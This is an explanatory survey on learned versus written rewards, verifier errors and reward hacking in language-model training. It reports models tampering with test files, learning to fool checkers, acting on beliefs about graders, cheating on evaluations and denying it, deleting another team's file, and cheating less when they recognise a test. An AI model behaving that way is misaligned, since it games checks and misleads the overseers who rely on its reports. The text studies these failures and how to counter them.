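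A robot that plans cautiously under this uncertainty goes around the lava. In another test, one sensor read some squares as grass and another read them as the target, although the two sensors' readings had always matched in the designer's environment. The written reward relied on one sensor, so a robot that followed it literally went to those squares. The cautious robot went to a target on which both readings matched. The designer's environment left the same ambiguity here as the recorded clips did with the feeding robot's spoon.

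The method must be given the environments the designer had in mind, and its range of possible true rewards must include some that penalise lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this range can be wider than the set of rewards the designer could have written. Exact calculation is usually impractical, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use an approximation that treats the written reward as a set of expert demonstrations in the designer's environment, with β determining how many. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and infers a common true reward from them, so designers don't have to find one formula that works in every environment.

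### When a checker is wrong

Language models often learn from verifiable rewards through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker scores each one, usually 1 or 0, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two answers out of eight pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing answer gets about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

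A *false negative* is a correct answer that the checker rejects. Plesner and colleagues mention a checker that compares text, so it rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the reference answer is the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Programming tasks are prone to false positives because a few tests cannot cover every input. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Rajan's audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

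*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors, which occur at a fixed rate, from systematic errors, which depend on the problem and the answer. A policy can learn to produce answers that trigger systematic errors, but it cannot learn to cause random ones, so the error rate can change during training when errors are systematic.

### Evidence that training tolerates errors

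Plesner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems and reversed all the test results for a chosen share of the groups. With no results reversed, the model scored 0.890 on other problems. The average score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the real loss could be larger than one point.

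The formula for the advantage explains much of this. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in that group, so if a share p of groups is reversed, the average policy gradient is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. When 20% of groups are reversed, the average gradient still points in the right direction, at 60% of its correct size.

This argument depends on errors that change from one attempt to the next. The researchers drew new errors each time the model was given a problem, so no wrong answer reliably earned a reward. When they replaced the tests with a language-model judge that predicted their results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge had only one run.

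Zhang studied errors that persist by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks. The reward came either from the tasks' own tests, about three per task, or from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the policies trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, and the statistical upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points.

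In training, the small test sets rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger sets rejected, and about 48% of these were actually wrong. But such programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance and repeated the design with two other small models, which makes the result more convincing. The experiments covered only short training of small models, and Zhang limits the claim to that setting.

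### Evidence that training amplifies them

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that the models could pass either by solving them or by tampering with the files that defined the puzzles and checked the answers. A separate calculation, hidden from training, showed which puzzles the models had actually solved.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then had the other models first imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which about 1.2% cheated. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, a common filter that removes failures but not successful cheating. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of puzzles, while one with 8 billion parameters hardly ever cheated despite the same preparation.

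Egashira and colleagues built faults into a checker for sums with decimals. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed the models' progress, because they learned to avoid that format. False positives did lasting harm. When the checker accepted nearly correct answers, it was accepting almost all of the models' answers by about step 50, and improvement then stalled.

Two other checkers each accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opening, the models began with it and still calculated mostly correctly, though they were less accurate in the end than with a sound checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the models wrote imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A checker with a low error rate at the start could still lead to a collapse, because the models learned to write the kind of answer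 it wrongly accepted.

### Why the results may differ

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose that the outcome depends on how many problems have the same wrong answer accepted by the reward function. They first analyse the best policy under a KL penalty. Two accepted answers to the same problem both have a reward of 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the starting policy. The best policy gives accepted answers to that problem more often, but the same share of them is wrong.

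Ordinary training differs from this because all problems share one set of network weights. Suppose the reward function accepts a certain wrong answer on one problem and rejects it on 63 others. Each rejection makes the answer less likely, even on the problem where it is accepted. If the reward function accepts the answer on all 64, nothing makes it less likely.

Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny network that learned 64 multiplications, each with one accepted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, 2.5% were wrong if each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% if all the problems shared one. The rise to 16.0% is within experimental error, but with a larger learning rate the percentage rose by 60 points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered.

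This could reconcile the two sets of findings, since the faults in Zhang's tests were specific to each task, whereas tampering with the checking files works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues have not measured this sharing in either study's models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. It still matters for repairing checkers, because in the tiny network, removing the shared wrong answer left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the same number of scattered ones, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate.

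### An exact checker and its flawed versions

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task whose true reward they could calculate exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and a language model has to name the features that explain the decision. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, the researchers could find every smallest set of features that settles each decision. The exact reward is higher when the model names the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

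They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact reward and against flawed versions of it, then scored every policy exactly. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any set of features that is enough, however padded | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Credits relevant features, with no penalty for others | 0.692 |
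| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Uses a rule list with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.865 |

With the two checkers that ignored padding, the model learned to name more features than it needed. In one run, the flawed score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The checker that looked only at the decision usually gave all the answers in a group the same score, because nearly every answer stated the right decision. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. The checker with the missing rule did no measurable harm because it still ranked explanations in almost the right order, and GRPO-style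 training depends mainly on that order.

The noise rates are not comparable with those of Plesner and colleagues, whose results look better. With ten features, misreading each one 15% of the time affects about 80% of answers.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that over-generous checkers are more dangerous than strict ones relative to their *selection error*, which is how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations and can be measured before training. Relative to this error, generous checkers did 2.3 times as much harm as strict ones, although the table shows that the noisiest checker did about as much total harm as the generous ones. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the checker that accepted any sufficient set did some harm every time, and the harm was clear in seven runs, but the loss was at most 0.10, compared with about 0.22 earlier. The language-model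 judge had only one run, so its good result needs repeating.

### What a checker cannot confirm

Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to label programs as correct or buggy. The label "correct" earned a reward b without any check, while "buggy" earned r only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, a model that finds such an input with probability p earns pr on average by trying and b for certain by bluffing. Trying should therefore win when

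pr / b > 1

One of their models found a valid input 73.5% of the time before training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. No run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time, and some runs slightly below it also stayed honest because practice raised p. Rewarding "buggy" much more caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

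Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that one cannot tell from a checker's verdicts alone, however many there are, which accepted answers are wrong. Training would produce the same record if every accepted answer were right, so only outside information can separate the two cases. They propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct each training step. They prove that this makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely at the current policy, if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward.

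### Learning what the grader rewards

Even a checker that makes no mistakes doesn't determine what the policy learns to pursue, as CoinRun showed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about whatever grades it and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

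A model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them, and it may distrust a claim about its grader that appears in a prompt. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

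grader gap = (how often the model uses the style if the grader favours it) − (how often it uses it if the grader opposes it)

If the two copies used the style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test that the model could complete only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did. To validate the measure, the researchers also applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. Its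 gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

These results come from a single training run before safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. They are still relevant to missing feedback, since a model that behaves well because it expects to be graded loses that reason when it believes nobody is grading.

### How often current models cheat on tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching for published answers or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to trying to cheat when asked.

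Newer models from the same two companies did better in a test that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026. It used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The difference between the July and December results doesn't measure a trend, because the two tests used different tasks and definitions. Gray Swan also counted agents that reached a goal in a harmful way, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team was using.

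A low rate may also depend on whether the model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on an artificial task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison covers only the artificial task. Running Gray Swan's scenarios with and without such a line would show how much of the low rate depends on the model knowing it is being tested.

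## Learned and directly specified rewards compared

A fair comparison needs tasks with a written reward that researchers can give to one policy and hide from another. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and scored every policy by the written reward. They removed the rules that ended an episode when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have revealed information about the hidden reward.

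### Results on the same tasks

| Task | Comparisons | Result against training on the written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 | Nearly as good |
| Eight robot tasks | 1,400, simulated judge | Slightly better |
| Beamrider and Pong | 3,300, simulated judge | As good or close |
| Seaquest and Qbert | Simulated judge | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Simulated judge | Worse |
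| Enduro | 5,500, people | Better |
| Qbert | 5,500, people | Never got past the first level |

Training on learned rewards was less stable than training on directly specified ones, and each result with human labels comes from a single run. On most of the robot tasks, human comparisons were 50% to 100% as useful as simulated ones. In the games, training with human labels often did about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect the short Qbert clips were too confusing to judge.

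The method also taught behaviours that had no written reward to compare with, such as the Hopper's backflips. HalfCheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to stay level with the traffic. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and the evidence of success is video rather than a score.

In the benchmark tasks, the directly specified reward defined success, so no learned reward could have been more correct. Where agents trained on a learned reward performed better, that reward must have been easier to learn from.

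### Reward shaping

In the racing game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars, which a policy that drives at random rarely manages. The people judging the clips tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and this reward shaping helped because the policy could learn from partial success. On the Ant robot task, human labels worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The written reward also had a bonus for standing upright, but it was cruder and helped less.

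*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a theory that could explain why human comparisons produce shaped rewards. The standard method assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose the only reward in a corridor is 10 for reaching a coin at the right-hand end. A clip of an agent walking towards the coin and a clip of it walking away both contain a reward of zero, but most people would prefer the first. They may be judging how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. In that case the reward model learns the *optimal advantage*, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines as

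A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy.

With a discount factor of 0.9, V* is 10 when the agent is one step from the coin, 9 at two steps and 8.1 at three. From two steps away, a step towards the coin has an advantage of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and a step back has an advantage of 0.9 × 8.1 − 9, or about −1.7. The written reward is 0 for both steps. A policy trained on the advantage can find the best action by looking only one step ahead.

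In this corridor, the advantage is the written reward plus potential shaping based on V*, so both have the same best policy. The shaping helps training in familiar situations, but it can mislead training in new ones because it makes the advantage depend on the route to the coin as well as the coin's value. If the coin moves to the left-hand end and no comparison showed it there, the learned function will still penalise steps to the left, whereas a written reward of 10 for touching the coin remains correct.

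People can write shaping rewards too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three written rewards for a small language model that answers questions with a search tool. One rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, and the other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward worked worst, even when success was measured by exact matches. The comparison covers one model and three random seeds.

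Partial credit has its own risks. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent that received credit only for overlapping words and made far too many searches before its training collapsed. Verma also warns that an agent rewarded for each field it fills in on a web form may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Rewarding filled fields only after a successful submission removes that incentive, but an agent that never succeeds then has nothing to learn from.

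### Programs and reward models on software and mathematics

Two papers describe language models trained with a checking program and a reward model, separately and together. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) covers software repair, with unit tests as the checking program. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) covers mathematics, with a program that compares final answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

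| Test | Program only | Reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, SWE-bench Live | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| Software, several languages | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.7 |
| Easy-to-check maths, trained on easy-to-check problems | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Hard-to-check maths, trained on easy-to-check problems | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Easy-to-check maths, trained on hard-to-check problems | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
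| Hard-to-check maths, trained on hard-to-check problems | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems checked by people, the combination of tests and reward model reached 54.8%, and the tests alone reached 51.8%. These experiments provide little evidence about learning from human preferences, because they compare a program with a network that has mostly learned to predict a program's results. The software reward model learned from test results, and Tao and colleagues note that most mathematical reward models learn from problems with checkable answers.

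The program did worst as a source of reward when the training problems had answers in awkward formats. The model trained with it then scored 47.4% on easy-to-check problems, below the 48.2% it had scored before reinforcement learning. In a separate test on hard-to-check answers, the better of the programs accepted 68% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of correct answers but also 46% of wrong ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that the choice between a program and a model as the checker mattered little when answers were mostly numbers, but a great deal when they were complex expressions.

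In software, the reward model helped more early in training than towards the end. Test results are a more faithful signal than the model's scores, but *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) points out that they are often sparse, delayed or resource-intensive to obtain.

The quality of the reward model mattered more than whether the agent used a reward model or the tests. With a poorly calibrated reward model, whose scores did not match the actual chance of success, the agent solved only 12.0% of SWE-bench Live tasks. Shum and colleagues had earlier found two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several solutions, but reinforcement learning improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch when they fine-tuned a model to check mathematical answers. The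 model became more accurate on a fixed test, but a policy then learned to fool it with single symbols and gibberish.

### Six points of comparison

| Question | Learned reward | Directly specified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the reward defined? | For any behaviour the network can read, however unfamiliar | Wherever the necessary measurement, test or reference answer exists |
| Where do its errors come from? | Wrong labels, missing labels and the network's extrapolation | Things the author left out or could not measure |
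| Can people inspect it? | Mostly by trying examples | By reading the rule, although its consequences may be hard to foresee |
| What happens when people are absent? | The network keeps scoring, and nobody corrects its errors | The rule stays the same, and nobody notices what it omits |
| What does a correction cost? | New comparisons, refitting and more policy training | A change to the rule and more policy training |
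| Which tasks can it express? | Those in which people recognise good behaviour | Those in which a program can measure it |

A directly specified reward may cover fewer cases than it seems to. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the example of a reward that checks whether a response matches the correct answer. Somebody has to supply that answer for each problem before training, and the check cannot score a question that has no reference answer.

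Being able to read a rule is useful, but it didn't prevent the failure in the boat race, where anyone could have read the scoring rule. Verma recommends testing a reward on handmade good, bad and nearly correct answers before training, then recording full attempts as well as their scores. Developers can do both with learned or directly specified rewards.

Labels for a simple task can be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Expert judgements would cost far more. Changing a formula is cheaper, but someone first has to work out what is wrong with it by trial and error. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that this process is slow and requires expertise in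 reinforcement learning.

### Is an exact reward safer?

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that tying the reward to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking". The argument is that written rewards are exact and exact rewards do not misgeneralise, so written rewards are safer where there is no human feedback.

A written reward applies the same rule every time, but that rule can differ from the true reward, as it does in the four simulated tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used.

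| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | To keep strict rules when few people were infected |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | To save money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Controlling some of the cars on a motorway | Counts only average speed | To block the slip road so that other cars could not join |
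| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that look watered | To visit a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

If an "exact" reward just means a written one, it cannot misgeneralise by definition, because reward misgeneralisation is a fault in a learned model. But the designer of a written reward also extrapolates from the situations they considered to all the others. The robot that drove through lava had a reward that worked in every environment its designer had in mind. Even when the reward is correct, the policy can learn the wrong goal, as in CoinRun.

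When a directly specified reward measures the goal itself, it is safer than a learned one, even if nobody is watching the model. Verma gives the example of finding an object in a picture, where the reward is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one. The model can only get a higher reward by placing the box better. A learned reward model might misjudge an unusual picture, but the overlap formula can't, as long as someone has drawn the correct box.

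The conclusion fails when the check is only a proxy for the goal. The speed formula gives its highest scores to the policy that causes the queue on the motorway's slip road. A person watching would see the queue, so removing the person removes the best chance of finding the fault. Verma rates the gap between check and goal as small for mathematical answers, small to medium for code, and large for web forms and how an agent searches. These ratings are one practitioner's judgement, but they show that rewards described as "verifiable" carry very different risks.

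A written reward also includes no estimate of its own uncertainty unless developers add one, as in inverse reward design. An ensemble of reward models may at least give different scores to an unfamiliar plant, whereas the tomato formula returns one number.

### Repairing a written reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward and learn only a correction, g:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

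To correct a written reward, researchers can train a policy on the current reward and have a judge compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. A network learns a correction to the written reward from these comparisons, and the cycle repeats. If the written reward already ranked a pair of trajectories correctly, the loss keeps the correction small for both. If it ranked them wrongly, the loss keeps the correction small for the better trajectory, so the network mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. In the motorway example, this means penalising the policy for blocking cars that are trying to join, rather than adding a bonus for letting them in.

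After two rounds, this method did better than learning a reward from scratch in three of the four tasks and equally well in the motorway task. Starting from a written reward was not enough by itself, since another method from 2025 that also learned a correction, but with the ordinary loss and a different choice of comparisons, did worse.

These experiments used a judge simulated from the true reward, and the results average only three runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. Each repair also needs new comparisons, so the method cannot correct later faults once people stop giving feedback.

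### Verifiable rewards with demonstrations

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, July 2026) combines a verifiable reward with one learned from demonstrations. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own outputs and keeps learning as the policy changes. The reward is

(1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the probability, according to the discriminator, that the output is a demonstration. This requires no new human judgements during training, yet the learned part of the reward still adapts to the policy's latest behaviour, unlike a frozen reward model.

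The method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% on a set of faulty Python programs, using human repairs as demonstrations, and kept its changes about as small as the human ones. Training on the tests alone gave about the same accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch.

The researchers also used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles in which a model can pass by altering the test. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. When then trained on the alterable test alone, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at all three KL settings tested. With the discriminator, it cheated about 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a model trained on the true reward. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became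 common, the discriminator classified it as typical of the policy.

Shum and colleagues add the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, to a point for passing the tests. A solution that fails the tests can therefore never score higher than one that passes, which limits the damage from a bad reward model but not from a bad test. A solution that passes by altering the test would still earn at least 1. Multiplying the two rewards instead lowers the reward for cheating towards zero if the discriminator recognises it. Damani and colleagues found that multiplying discouraged cheating better than adding on Countdown-Code, but the choice made little difference on the Python repairs.

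It is less clear why cheating fell as low as 1%. If a kind of output makes up a share p of the demonstrations and q of the policy's outputs, an ideal discriminator gives it a score of p / (p + q). Suppose the score depends only on whether the test has changed. When the policy cheats 96% of the time, a cheating answer gets about 0.09 and an honest one 0.96. When the policy cheats only 1% of the time, a cheating answer gets 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, because cheating is now more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's outputs. An ideal discriminator would therefore push the rate back up towards at least 10%. The real discriminator reduced cheating further than this simple theory predicts, so the result may depend on details of its training.

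The demonstrations for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, so the experiment does not test whether human examples would prevent cheating. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can be unstable, depends on which features the discriminator sees, and needs a moderate number of demonstrations as well as a verifiable reward. They used 15,000 training puzzles and 22,000 program repairs. In the puzzles, the discriminator could see the altered test in the submitted files, but a subtler trick might leave nothing unusual to detect. A correct solution unlike any demonstration could also receive a low reward.
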